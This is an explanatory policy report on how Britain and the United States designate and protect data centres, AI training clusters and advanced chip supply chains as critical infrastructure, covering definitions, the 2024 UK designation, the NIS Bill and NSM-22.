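# Protective security designation for AI data centres and advanced chip supply chains

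## What it means to designate and protect critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the term governments use for facilities, systems and networks whose loss or compromise would seriously harm essential services, the economy or national security. Examples include power stations, water works and payment systems. Designation is a formal government decision that a sector, company or site belongs in this category, which can bring support or duties. Protective security consists of measures such as fences, guards, staff vetting and computer network defences that protect a site or shipment against deliberate harm. Governments are now working out how far these ideas should extend to data centres, to the places where companies train the most capable AI models, and to the chips inside them.

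### The official definitions

British officials use the term critical national infrastructure, or CNI. *Contact Us*, a web page of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British state's technical authority on physical and personnel security, gives the official definition. CNI covers assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, and the workers who run them, if their "loss or compromise" could have a "major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services", taking into account casualties and economic and social effects. It also covers those whose loss or compromise could have a significant impact on national security, defence or the functioning of the state. NPSA also includes some sites that no essential service depends on but that could endanger the public, such as civil nuclear and chemical sites.

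Congress wrote the American definition in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, and it is still law. It covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction" of them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report for American legislators, calls this definition asset-centric and consequence-oriented, meaning that officials identify assets and then work out what would happen if they stopped working.

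On their plain wording, the British definition covers a site that matters only for what someone might steal from it, and the American definition does not. This difference matters more for AI than for power stations, because an intruder can copy a trained model without affecting the building, the machines or the service. That is plainly a "compromise" in the British sense, but it is hard to call it incapacity or destruction, as the American definition requires. An American site could still qualify because its destruction would be debilitating, and its operator could then guard against theft as well.

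A lead agency is responsible for each sector. In Britain this is a Lead Government Department, which decides which parts of its sector are critical and makes sure they have protective security. NPSA advises on physical and personnel measures, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on cyber security, and a smaller body on countering eavesdropping. The American equivalent is a Sector Risk Management Agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates these agencies across sixteen sectors, none of which is specific to data centres.

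In *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the standard argument for government involvement in the security of private property. It accepted that commercial motives often produce high standards, but said the national harm from a serious failure could far exceed the loss to any one operator, so an operator acting sensibly in its own interest will still spend too little on security. DSIT added that existing regulators each watch their own industry's suppliers and so miss the risk that builds up when the whole economy depends on the same data centres. It argued for action as a precaution, describing some risks as under-mitigated without claiming that a disaster had already happened.

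### Four questions for every designation

Regimes that share the phrase "critical infrastructure" can have little else in common. Four questions bring out the differences:

- What does the government designate: a sector, a company or a site?
- What test does it apply?
- What follows: advice, support, legal duties, or powers for the state to step in?
- When does it review the decision?

How much counts as critical infrastructure in the United States depends heavily on whether the government designates sectors, companies or individual assets. CISA estimated that its proposed rules on reporting cyber incidents, which apply by sector and, mostly, by size, would cover more than 300,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. The agency's list of individually critical assets had 1,404 entries in May 2021, with only 88 in the top tier. The list of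 Systemically Important Entities, which the Biden administration ordered in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), covers companies and falls somewhere between the two. Describing a US data centre as "critical infrastructure" is therefore very imprecise unless the writer specifies which list is meant.

Britain designates critical infrastructure in two stages. Ministers name a sector, and the lead department then identifies the critical elements within it. Bryant (2024) announced the designation of data infrastructure in *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure*. In January 2025, NPSA's page listed fourteen sectors, including data centres, although the text above the list still said thirteen. NPSA's *Critical National Infrastructure* states that not every building in a designated sector is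 critical. Asked about foreign-made wind turbines, the energy minister Michael Shanks (2025), in *Energy*, answered that his department assesses all infrastructure by the effect of its loss, whoever owns it.

The consequences of designation range from almost nothing to direct command. The mildest is advice. Designation may also bring funding, as when American officials use the asset list to inform preparedness grants to states. The reporting rules would require covered cyber incidents to be reported within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Stricter regimes set a design basis threat, an official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. The strongest powers resemble those of the American Secretary of Energy, who can order grid operators to take emergency measures during a declared grid security emergency.

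Designation can also be entirely separate from duties. In its 2023 consultation, DSIT treated CNI status for data centres as an option to explore alongside voluntary measures, and proposed a separate statutory framework to impose the obligations.

Official commitments on review tend to be loose. Penny Mordaunt (2020), then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *Infrastructure* that departments' choices of critical elements "are reviewed periodically". Baroness Anderson (2025) said in *National Security* that lead departments routinely assess risks to CNI within a classified national assessment. American law requires a yearly update of the asset list, and the 2024 memorandum added sector risk plans every two years. Political decisions can disrupt any such timetable. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements under which companies and officials had conferred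 in confidence since 2006, and in late November 2026 the White House announced a further drive in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

### How officials judge criticality

NCSC's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* sets out the British method in five steps. A department maps the essential functions of its sector, identifies the systems that provide each function, and assesses how compromising a system would affect the sector. It then maps the supporting systems and organisations in more detail, and finally assesses the effect on other sectors. Officials therefore start with a function, such as supplying drinking water, and consider a pumping station only because the function needs it. The British scale measures impact on essential services, the economy and life, according to CIPedia's *Criticality Scale*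 entry. The American asset programme has used four measures since 2009, each with a threshold: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and harm to national security.

Severity and the number of people affected are the obvious considerations when deciding which sites to designate as critical. Three others are as important for distinguishing a critical site from a merely large one.

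How critical a service is depends partly on how soon its failure causes harm. A power cut endangers a hospital's patients within minutes unless its generators start, while a town with a full reservoir may not be affected by a failed pump until the next day. A longer delay gives more time to repair the fault or find another supply.

The availability of substitutes matters just as much, and planners have misjudged it since the 1940s. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea of critical infrastructure to the interwar years, when American and British theorists first speculated that long-range bombing of an enemy's industry might win a war with relatively few resources. During the Second World War, Allied planners searched the Axis economies for the few plants whose destruction would bring down the rest, but struggled to find them. Raids that hit their targets often achieved less than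 expected because the wider economy adapted. Modern resilience policy applies this lesson to defence by building in enough redundancy that no single asset is critical.

Infrastructure is also ranked by how much other services depend on it. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, because it can spread in a rapid "domino effect" to water, communications and transport. Electricity ranks high on every list for this reason. A data centre's rank depends on who its customers are, so one that clears bank payments would rank above one that stores archived video, even if the buildings look identical from outside.

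Designating critical infrastructure is not an exact science, and it has gone badly in the United States. The national asset database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and inspectors found that it listed petting zoos and water parks alongside dams and nuclear plants. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered subway stations individually. A list of AI sites would raise the same problem, since a campus of several buildings on one power supply could be one entry or many. Congress tightened the rules in 2007, and the list became far shorter. But the Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that nine of twelve CISA officials and all ten outside stakeholders asked about the list questioned its relevance and usefulness. Some states had stopped contributing, partly because they lacked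 the expertise to model the effects of a failure.

### Why the lists of sites are secret

Governments publish lists of critical sectors but usually withhold the lists of sites. When an MP asked how many critical sites were in Cambridgeshire, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government does not publicly communicate their location or identity (Jarvis, *Infrastructure*, 2025). Only cleared officials can access the CNI Knowledge Base, the digital map that holds the results of the British assessments. The United States classifies its prioritised asset list, and the 2024 memorandum ruled out publishing the list of Systemically Important Entities.

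Jarvis gave no reason, but the wartime history suggests one. An attacker could find in a good list of critical sites the answer that the bomber planners lacked. The dependencies are probably more sensitive than the addresses. Jarvis (2025), in *National Security*, explained in an earlier answer that the Knowledge Base records the systems that keep each critical system running and the links between sectors. A reader could therefore learn which modest substation to attack to stop something much better guarded.

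Keeping the location of a very large data centre secret does little to protect it, since a facility that draws as much electricity as a town is difficult to hide. A government can still conceal how it ranks the site and what it knows about the weak points, but outsiders then cannot check whether the ranking is any good. The petting zoos listed as critical assets were discovered only because an inspector examined the list.

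### What a frontier training cluster is

A frontier training cluster is a large set of linked AI chips, usually at one site, on which a company trains its most capable models. Sergio Cruzes's *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes thousands of accelerators synchronised so closely that they act as a single system. (Cruzes is an engineer at Ciena, which sells optical networks, but wrote in a personal capacity.) Accelerators, which policy documents call advanced chips, are processors built for training AI models and for inference (running a finished model for its users). Many are under export control. During training, each chip works on its share of a calculation and exchanges results with the others before moving on to the next step. The cluster therefore depends on the network between the chips as much as on the chips themselves, and a fault in one part can hold up the rest.

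Power limits how large an AI data centre can be. Cruzes puts large AI sites at tens to hundreds of megawatts. Training clusters can require hundreds, and the load swings quickly as the chips move in and out of step. Laws that regulate data centres by size usually refer to rated IT load, the electrical power a site can supply to its computing equipment. For example, 100 megawatts would supply about 3,300 racks of 30 kilowatts each.

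Air cooling also becomes inadequate at about that density. Cruzes writes that beyond roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts a rack, operators need liquid cooling, and either pipe the liquid directly to the chips or immerse the whole machine in it. An attacker could therefore damage pumps and water supplies as well as transformers and fibre links.

The most valuable asset at an AI data centre may be its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without repeating the training. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade the protection of weights by the strength of the attacker it is meant to stop, from amateurs to the most capable states.

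Ordinary data centres include colocation centres, where the operator rents space, power and cooling to many customers who install their own machines, and cloud data centres, where the provider owns the machines and rents out computing. Cloud providers commonly divide each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres designed to fail independently, so that customers can move work from a failed zone to a working one. Cruzes, however, rates the portability of AI training as low, compared with medium for inference and high for batch data analysis, because few other sites can offer the same power, cooling and network together.

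A cluster used only for training meets some criteria of criticality but not others. Substitutes are scarce, but an outage would delay the company's next model without disrupting hospital records or payments. The case for designating such a site looks weak under the essential-services half of the British definition and much stronger under the national-security half. The essential-services case becomes stronger if the same chips also serve a model to millions of users, and it will strengthen further as other sectors come to rely on those models.

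### Four harms

An outage is an interruption of service from any cause. DSIT's consultation listed equipment malfunction and extreme weather alongside hostile acts. An outage will affect the customers of a cloud or colocation centre sooner than the owner of a training cluster. The usual remedy for outages is spare capacity.

Sabotage is deliberate damage, whether by explosives, malicious code or an insider with site access. It often causes an outage, but not always. If someone tampers with a model during training, the data centre may keep running with no sign of a fault.

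A thief who copies model weights or chip designs leaves the owner's versions intact. Backup generators do not protect against this, and the owner cannot undo the theft because the thief keeps the copy. Some measures against outages also make theft easier. For example, a company that stores its model at five sites to prevent interruptions in service gives a thief five possible targets.

The remaining harm is the loss or diversion of chips, which can happen before there is a data centre to protect. Loss includes robbery from a lorry or warehouse. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a user or country for which they were not licensed. The main defence is chain of custody, a record of who held the shipment at each step between factory and installation. The commercial incentive to prevent diversion can be weaker than for any other harm, including robbery, because a supplier whose chips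 are diverted after the sale may already have been paid in full.

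## The United Kingdom: data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. Officials had published security advice for them in 2022 and consulted on regulation in 2023. In November 2025, ministers introduced a bill to impose legal duties on data centres. Parliament was still working on the bill in late November 2026, so for more than two years after the designation, the law set no minimum standard for their security.

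### The 2022 guidance

NCSC and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (now NPSA) jointly published guidance on data centre security in 2022. It is written for data centre operators and for the customers who keep machines or data in their facilities, and it is not legally binding. It treats physical, personnel and cyber security together, which makes sense because an intruder who cannot get through a firewall may be able to get a job as a technician.

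The outermost area is the perimeter. NPSA's general approach to physical security is to deter, detect and delay intruders. Fences and lighting deter casual intruders, sensors and cameras detect determined ones, and walls and locked doors delay them. The delay has to last until guards or police arrive, so a fence that someone can cut in two minutes gives little protection to a site twenty minutes from the nearest police station, unless there are more barriers behind it. At a data centre, the perimeter must also enclose the generators, fuel tanks, transformers and cooling plant, which are often outside the main building.

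The data hall holds the servers. Several customers may share one hall in a colocation centre, and each customer's engineers have a legitimate reason to enter it. Operators therefore can't keep customers apart at the front door and need locked racks, cages, access lists and entry records inside the hall. A training cluster with a single owner has no neighbouring tenants, but everyone admitted to its hall comes close to equipment that may hold the model weights. Liquid cooling also means that plumbers, as well as computer engineers, now need access to the hall.

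A meet-me room is where telecoms companies bring their cables into the building and connect them to customers and to each other. It is usually small, but a lot of traffic passes through it. Someone who cuts the cables there can isolate the building even while all its servers are running, and someone who attaches a device can try to intercept traffic. Engineers from competing companies need regular access, so the useful controls are cameras, locked racks, and checks on who comes in and what they carry. A second room on a separate cable route limits the damage from a cut, but it also has to be guarded.

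Personnel security covers vetting people before they start work and monitoring their behaviour afterwards. It has to extend to guards, cleaners and contractors as well as the operator's own engineers, since a cleaner may have a pass to every room.

The last area is the supply chain, which includes equipment makers, maintenance firms and the software companies that connect remotely to a building's power and cooling controls. A customer depends on the operator, who depends on a contractor, who may depend on a subcontractor, so each contract has to pass the security requirements down. Voluntary guidance is weakest here because a small operator can build a better fence itself but cannot make a large equipment maker change its product.

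The guidance also predates the current generation of training sites. It is a sensible basis for protecting any data centre, but stopping a capable state from copying model weights requires a stricter standard, such as the upper levels of RAND's scale.

### From consultation to designation

From 14 December 2023, DSIT consulted for ten weeks on regulating data centres. After Labour won the general election in July 2024, the new government granted them CNI status and left the legal duties for later.

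The 2024 designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI) was the first since space and defence were designated in 2015, according to Tech Monitor's *UK designates data centres as critical national infrastructure to boost cybersecurity*. Slaughter and May's *Designating UK data centres as critical national infrastructure* describes data centres as having equal status with thirteen existing sectors, including energy, water and health.

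A dedicated team of government officials was set up to monitor and anticipate threats to data centres. Capacity Media's *Data centres gain protected status in UK as ‘Critical National Infrastructure’* reports that the team would have priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and could coordinate with the emergency services. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the change would allow "better coordination and cooperation with the government against cyber criminals and unexpected events".

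All this support came from the state and required nothing of operators in return. Priority access helps most in a crisis that hits many organisations at once, when NCSC has to choose whom to help first. It helps much less if an operator neglects its defences in ordinary times, because the designation gave nobody the power to inspect that operator or order improvements. The designation also didn't change the rules on who may buy a data centre. A merger specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons said it created no immediate extra requirement for national security screening of deals, though he pointed to possible changes later.

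CNI status may soon prevent data centre operators from paying ransoms. *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, a Cabinet Office press release from December 2026, announced a planned ban on ransom payments by public bodies and CNI providers. Its examples run "from power stations to transport hubs" and do not include data centres. If the ban applies to every operator in a CNI sector, the 2024 designation, which at first brought only benefits, will also carry a prohibition, and a colocation company locked out of its own systems will have one fewer way to recover them. If it applies only to critical sites, the company will need to know whether the government regards its site as one.

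### Finding the critical sites within the sector

Officials still have to identify the critical sites within the sector. NCSC's method starts from an essential function, which makes it hard to apply to data centres because the functions they support usually belong to other organisations. A colocation operator may not know what its tenants' machines do, so operators can give officials only some of the information they need. Officials also need the departments responsible for health, finance and transport to work out which systems their sectors cannot do without and where those systems run.

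Suppose a payments system runs in two buildings forty kilometres apart. If either building can take over the full load immediately, losing one does little harm, and neither may count as critical on its own. If the second building needs six hours to take over, the relevant harm is six hours of missed payments. If both buildings draw power from the same substation, the substation may be more critical than either building.

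Backup data centres can fail together even without an attack. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, gives the example of two separate data centres serving one NHS trust that both failed because of the July 2022 heatwave. Most clinical IT systems went down at three hospitals, and the trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs.

The policy paper also estimates that ten operators earn 80 per cent of the sector's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity. This makes officials' task easier in one way, because they can cover most of the market by talking to ten companies. But a fault in one company's procedures or software could affect many buildings at once, and assessing each building separately would tend to miss that risk.

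A reorganisation in Whitehall complicates the work. DSIT ran the consultation and announced the designation, but DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports that its cyber security team moved in July 2026 to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A method that depends on officials' knowledge of particular sites and their contacts in other departments will work less well if either is lost in the move.

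### The Bill and its progress

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would amend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, Britain's existing cyber security rules for essential services such as energy, transport, water and health. It would add data centres to those services, much as the EU's NIS2 Directive does. A minister defended the precise scope of the regulations by telling Parliament that "we regulate only where we must", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

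Progress on the Bill has been slow. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that it has been in development for more than five years. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025, the Commons completed its third reading on 16 June 2026, and the Lords took it through committee in September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). In October, peers defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security (Martin, 2026).

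By 24 November the Bill was back in the Commons, where MPs considered the Lords' amendments. This is the final stage before Royal Assent, when the two Houses pass a bill back and forth until they agree on the wording. MPs rejected a change to Lords Amendment 33 by 278 votes to 93, with Labour and the Conservatives on opposite sides, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November.

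After Royal Assent, ministers will still have to bring the data centre provisions into force through secondary legislation before any data centre is under a duty. Much of the detail will also come in that legislation. In December 2026, operators are therefore still preparing for the regime.

### What the Bill would require

The UK government describes these main duties for a data centre that meets the size thresholds:

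- Its operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the network and information systems on which the service relies, and to limit the impact of incidents.
- It must report significant incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Bill as introduced requires a first notification within 24 hours of the operator learning of the incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.
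- Within three months of designation it must give Ofcom its name, address, contact details and nominated representatives, and must then report significant changes.

The "appropriate and proportionate" standard does not specify how high an operator must build a fence or how thoroughly it must vet a cleaner. A statutory code of practice will guide Ofcom's assessments, and secondary legislation may add requirements on physical as well as cyber resilience. The main duty concerns the security of network and information systems, so a fence is relevant to it insofar as it protects those systems or keeps the service running. Until the detailed rules exist, it is unclear how much of the 2022 guidance will become compulsory.

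The reporting test for data centres covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact as well as those that did, so operators will have to report serious near misses. It also covers service interruptions where no network has been compromised, such as those caused by a cooling failure. Secondary legislation will define "significant". If the threshold is too low, Ofcom will receive many reports about minor faults, but if it is too high, Ofcom will miss the early failures that near-miss reporting is supposed to reveal.

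Business Quarter reports that the Bill would also extend technology providers' obligations to notify customers of significant incidents. In a colocation centre, this may be more useful than notifying the regulator, because the tenants are the ones who can move their work elsewhere or disconnect their machines.

Ofcom would be able to demand information, inspect premises, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while a breach continues. The 2024 designation created none of these powers. Regardless of a data centre's size, the UK government exempts services that the intelligence agencies provide and those that handle secret or top secret data for the state, but the rules will otherwise apply to data centres run by or for the Crown. A site built for classified AI work would therefore fall outside the regime and need protection under the government's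 own security rules.

Two further powers address the supply chain problem that voluntary guidance cannot solve. Under one, regulators could designate an individual company as a critical supplier. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the company must supply goods or services to a regulated organisation, and disruption to that supply must be likely to significantly affect the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. A firm that remotely manages the cooling of thirty data centres looks like a good candidate. A maker of AI chips is a harder case, because installed chips would keep working if deliveries stopped. The halt would delay new capacity, but harm to daily life might take a long time to appear.

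The other power is proposed in amendments published in August 2026, which Martin (2026) reports on in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. They would let a senior minister order companies, including data centre operators, to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to modify, disable or remove equipment already installed. The power is modelled on the law that Britain used to restrict Huawei equipment in 5G networks, but would be less transparent. Ministers would have to publish a notice that they had given a direction, naming the company that received it but not the supplier.

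If a minister secretly tells one operator to remove a make of power controller, other operators may keep buying the same device. Ministers could send each of them a separate direction, but they would have to know which operators use the device. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, defended the powers, saying they let the government "act before a threat materialises, not just after the damage is done".

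AI came up in the debate mainly as a source of attacks. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes an amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones for a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or was used as a weapon. The government resisted it, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the government's amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

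The Bill covers the security of AI sites in less detail, and its size thresholds do not distinguish AI chips from other computing equipment. The government held a separate call for views on secure AI infrastructure in early 2026.

### The thresholds applied to four sites

A data centre comes into scope at a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, enough for about 33 racks of 30 kilowatts each. The threshold is 10 megawatts for an enterprise data centre, which the UK government defines as one operated solely for its owner's IT needs.

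A site that drew 1.3 megawatts from the grid and used 0.3 megawatts of that for cooling and other overheads would have a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, just enough to be in scope.

These four invented sites show how the rule works:

| Site | Rated IT load | Users | Threshold | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation centre that runs an ambulance dispatch system | 0.8 MW | Several customers | 1 MW | No |
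| Colocation centre that stores archived video | 1.5 MW | Several customers | 1 MW | Yes |
| Insurer's private data centre | 8 MW | Owner only | 10 MW | No |
| AI training campus | 300 MW | Owner only | 10 MW | Yes |

Rated load ranks the two colocation centres in the wrong order if the aim is to protect the most important services. People can die within minutes if the dispatch system fails, while the video archive can probably be offline for a week without serious harm. Rated load is useful in law because it is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is a poor guide to who would be harmed by an outage. The critical supplier power could fill part of this gap, since a regulator might use it to designate the smaller centre for supplying the ambulance service.

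Ofcom's register will therefore differ from the classified list of critical sites. The register will include every operator above the thresholds, even those whose sites contain nothing critical. The classified list could include the smaller colocation centre and leave out the larger one. Outsiders will be able to infer almost nothing from an operator's presence on the register about whether the government considers its site critical.

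If the insurer rented part of its building to another company, the site would no longer serve only its owner. The 1 megawatt threshold would then apply, and the site's 8 megawatts would bring it into scope. Some companies may decide that the rent from their spare space is not worth the extra regulation.

The government's own case study may also fall outside the new data centre rules. If the NHS trust whose systems failed in 2022 owned both data centres and used them only for itself, the 10 megawatt threshold would apply, and a hospital's computer rooms probably draw far less. The existing rules for health services could still cover the trust.

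The training campus exceeds its threshold thirty times over, so it would be in scope under either threshold, whether or not the owner also sells access to its models. Neither private nor foreign ownership exempts a frontier training cluster in Britain from the Bill. Mondaq notes that the obligations apply to operators established abroad if they deliver the service in the UK.

The duties fit the campus less well. They are meant to keep a service running, but the campus's only customer is its operator. A week without power would mainly delay the company's own work, and Ofcom might reasonably ask whether the impact was significant for anyone else. Theft of model weights, by contrast, could cause grave harm without interrupting the service. The reporting test also covers incidents that affect the security of the systems used to provide the service, and "any other incidents" with a significant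 impact in the UK. A theft of weights would probably qualify on one of those grounds, but the secondary legislation could remove any doubt by including theft among the factors that make an incident significant.

### The Data Centre Covenant

The newest British policy is an incentive, the Data Centre Covenant, which the chancellor, John Healey, announced with the Budget on 28 October 2026. Developers who meet its tests can get help with grid connections, which can take years. Many developers want this help more than anything else the government can offer. *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts Britain's present capacity at about 2 gigawatts and cites a government estimate that the country will need around 6 in 2030.

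The five tests cover energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and British suppliers, and security. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) summarises the security test as secure computing for the NHS and other public services, information-sharing with the government and NCSC, and cyber standards above the baseline. ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* adds that operators should plan with their suppliers for foreseeable disruption and join government exercises that test how to prioritise essential services when capacity is short.

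The exercises may be the most useful part. In a shortage of power or computing, somebody will have to decide whether a hospital's work takes precedence over a company's training run, and the exercises could reveal beforehand if contracts prevent this. The meaning of "above-baseline" standards is less clear, since the Bill's baseline for data centres is not yet in force. Neither summary of the test includes a requirement specific to model weights.

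The Covenant is voluntary. All data centres are "encouraged" to meet the tests, but "strategic" ones must do so to qualify for the extra help. A Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the minister for AI, will consider support for those projects. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) lists the possible rewards, which include grid capacity that other projects have given up and, for "exceptionally strategic" sites, temporary on-site power generation.

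The definition of "strategic" remains unsettled, as Legal 500 points out, and the government's stated aims support several readings. Healey told Parliament that he wanted to keep sensitive data used by public services and the armed forces in Britain, according to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*, which suggests that a site's status should depend on who uses it. The target of 6 gigawatts favours large sites. The law firm's summary also says that the most strategically important sites should contribute to British AI hardware, which is an industrial policy aim. A 5 megawatt building full of military records could be strategic on one of these readings and not on another, as could a 500 megawatt campus training a foreign company's private model.

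"Strategic" and "critical" are also different judgements. Officials judge a site critical by the harm its loss would do, which they can normally assess only once other services depend on it. They would judge a project strategic while it is still waiting for power. The Covenant could nevertheless make some sites critical. If a training campus agreed to supply secure computing to the NHS in return for an earlier power connection, hospitals might rely on it after a few years, and the essential-services case for protecting it would then be much stronger than when it opened.

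A grid connection is hard to withdraw from a running data centre, so ministers would have little leverage over a developer that promised high security standards and failed to maintain them once connected. The security test's effectiveness will therefore depend on the conditions ministers attach before connection, and on whether the Bill gives Ofcom enough power to enforce standards afterwards.

### Investment, planning and the case for security

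Critics can reasonably object that CNI status did more for investment and planning than for security, and the announcement contains plenty of evidence for this. In its September 2024 press release, the UK government said the move would reassure businesses that Britain was a safe place to invest in data centres, and pointed to a planning application made the same day for a site in Hertfordshire costing nearly £4 billion. Amazon's cloud business had announced £8 billion of British spending the day before. The law firm CMS, in *Data Centres officially designated as “Critical National Infrastructure”*, expected the new status to encourage more investment.

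After designation, the government moved faster to help developers than to impose security duties on operators. Clark and colleagues report that English planning authorities must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and that developers can opt to have ministers decide their applications instead of local councils. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a draft national policy statement goes further and proposes a "presumption of consent" for projects that take the ministerial route. The security duties reached Parliament fourteen months after designation and were still before it a year later.

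The government replies that safety and investment go together. In its 2024 press release, it argued that greater resilience would help Britain lead in data security and support economic growth. It also noted that DSIT had announced earlier that summer that it intended to introduce the Bill, so designation was never meant to be the whole policy. On this account, ministers could provide the new team of officials and priority access to the NCSC without waiting for Parliament.

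That reply is partly right. The immediate benefits of designation were modest security measures, and the planning changes came through separate decisions that ministers could have made without CNI status. But the objection is right about the order of events. The UK government conceded in a March 2026 policy paper, eighteen months after designation, that there were "currently no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience". Throughout that period, a careless operator could have benefited from better standing with investors without improving its defences.

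Others think the Bill itself does too little. Martin reports that the Lords' National Resilience Committee said in November 2026 that the Bill would provide "useful baseline requirements" but that "its scope is limited". The committee wanted wider regulation, and regulators with enough resources to enforce it. Resources matter especially for Ofcom, which will need staff who understand transformers and liquid cooling as well as networks.

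Industry, by contrast, complains that the Bill could regulate some data centres twice. A cloud company that runs its own data centres already has duties under the NIS regulations as a cloud computing provider, and the Bill could add duties for the same buildings as data centre services. Microsoft asked for an explicit exclusion for data centres that exist only to support another regulated digital service, according to Mondaq. Without one, engineers could have to file two reports on the same power failure while still trying to restore the service.

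Microsoft has a good case that the rules duplicate paperwork, but a weaker one for excluding cloud companies' own data centres. The two sets of duties overlap, but cloud rules concern a service that customers reach over the internet, while data centre rules also cover the building, its power and its cooling. The exclusion would remove some of the country's largest data centres from the new regime, and could mean that a small colocation centre's generators are supervised more closely than those of a site a hundred times its size. A single incident report that satisfied both regulators would remove most of the duplication and still let Ofcom inspect the building.

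## The United States: sixteen sectors and no sector for data centres

Britain gave data centres a sector of their own in 2024 and is still working on the duties that go with it. In the United States, most data centres probably belong to at least one of the sixteen existing sectors, but they have no sector of their own. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Within months, a House subcommittee, a think tank and an advocacy group had all considered whether the federal government should create one.

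### How National Security Memorandum 22 works

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) on 30 April 2024 to replace an Obama directive from 2013. It instructs federal agencies but places no duties directly on companies, and a later president can change it without Congress's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), the Secretary of Homeland Security is responsible for the whole system and acts through the director of CISA, who is the National Coordinator.

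Each sector has a lead agency that is supposed to understand it. The Treasury leads on financial services, the Department of Energy on energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency on water. The Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten of the sixteen sectors and has delegated the work for nine of them to CISA, according to congressional testimony by Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. CISA therefore does the work of a lead agency for more than half the sectors, while also coordinating all the other lead agencies.

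This work is meant to run in a two-year cycle. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*, each lead agency assesses the risks to its own sector and writes a plan to manage them. CISA then assesses risks that cross sectors, such as a power failure that stops water pumps. The first cycle was due to end in 2025 with a new national plan to replace the 2013 one, according to CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats*.

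CISA also has to compile the unpublished list of Systemically Important Entities, the organisations whose failure could cause cascading harm nationwide. Agencies are supposed to use it to decide which companies get information and help first, and which need stricter risk management. A large cloud company could already be on the list even though there is no data centre sector, and outsiders would not know.

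As in Britain, duties usually come from separate laws, and the Congressional Research Service reports two cases that show how loosely these laws are tied to sector membership. Congress gave the Transportation Security Administration power to regulate pipeline operators, but the agency relied on voluntary cooperation for many years. It issued binding directives only after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. Chemicals are still one of the sixteen sectors, even though the compulsory anti-terrorism programme for chemical plants expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it.

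### Where data centres fall now

The information technology sector covers hardware manufacturers, software developers, service providers and the internet. The communications sector covers wired, wireless and satellite services. A colocation centre where many networks interconnect fits both descriptions, and Montgomery testified that data centres and cloud infrastructure fall partly under each. A bank's own data centre also supports the financial sector, which the Treasury leads. On a plain reading, the IT sector's description is also broad enough to include chip designers and AI developers.

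Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, complains that the framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk to data centres or leading the response to an attack (quoted in ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances). The American Security Project's think tank report *Securing the Stack* (2026) goes further and claims that no federal agency is responsible for either task.

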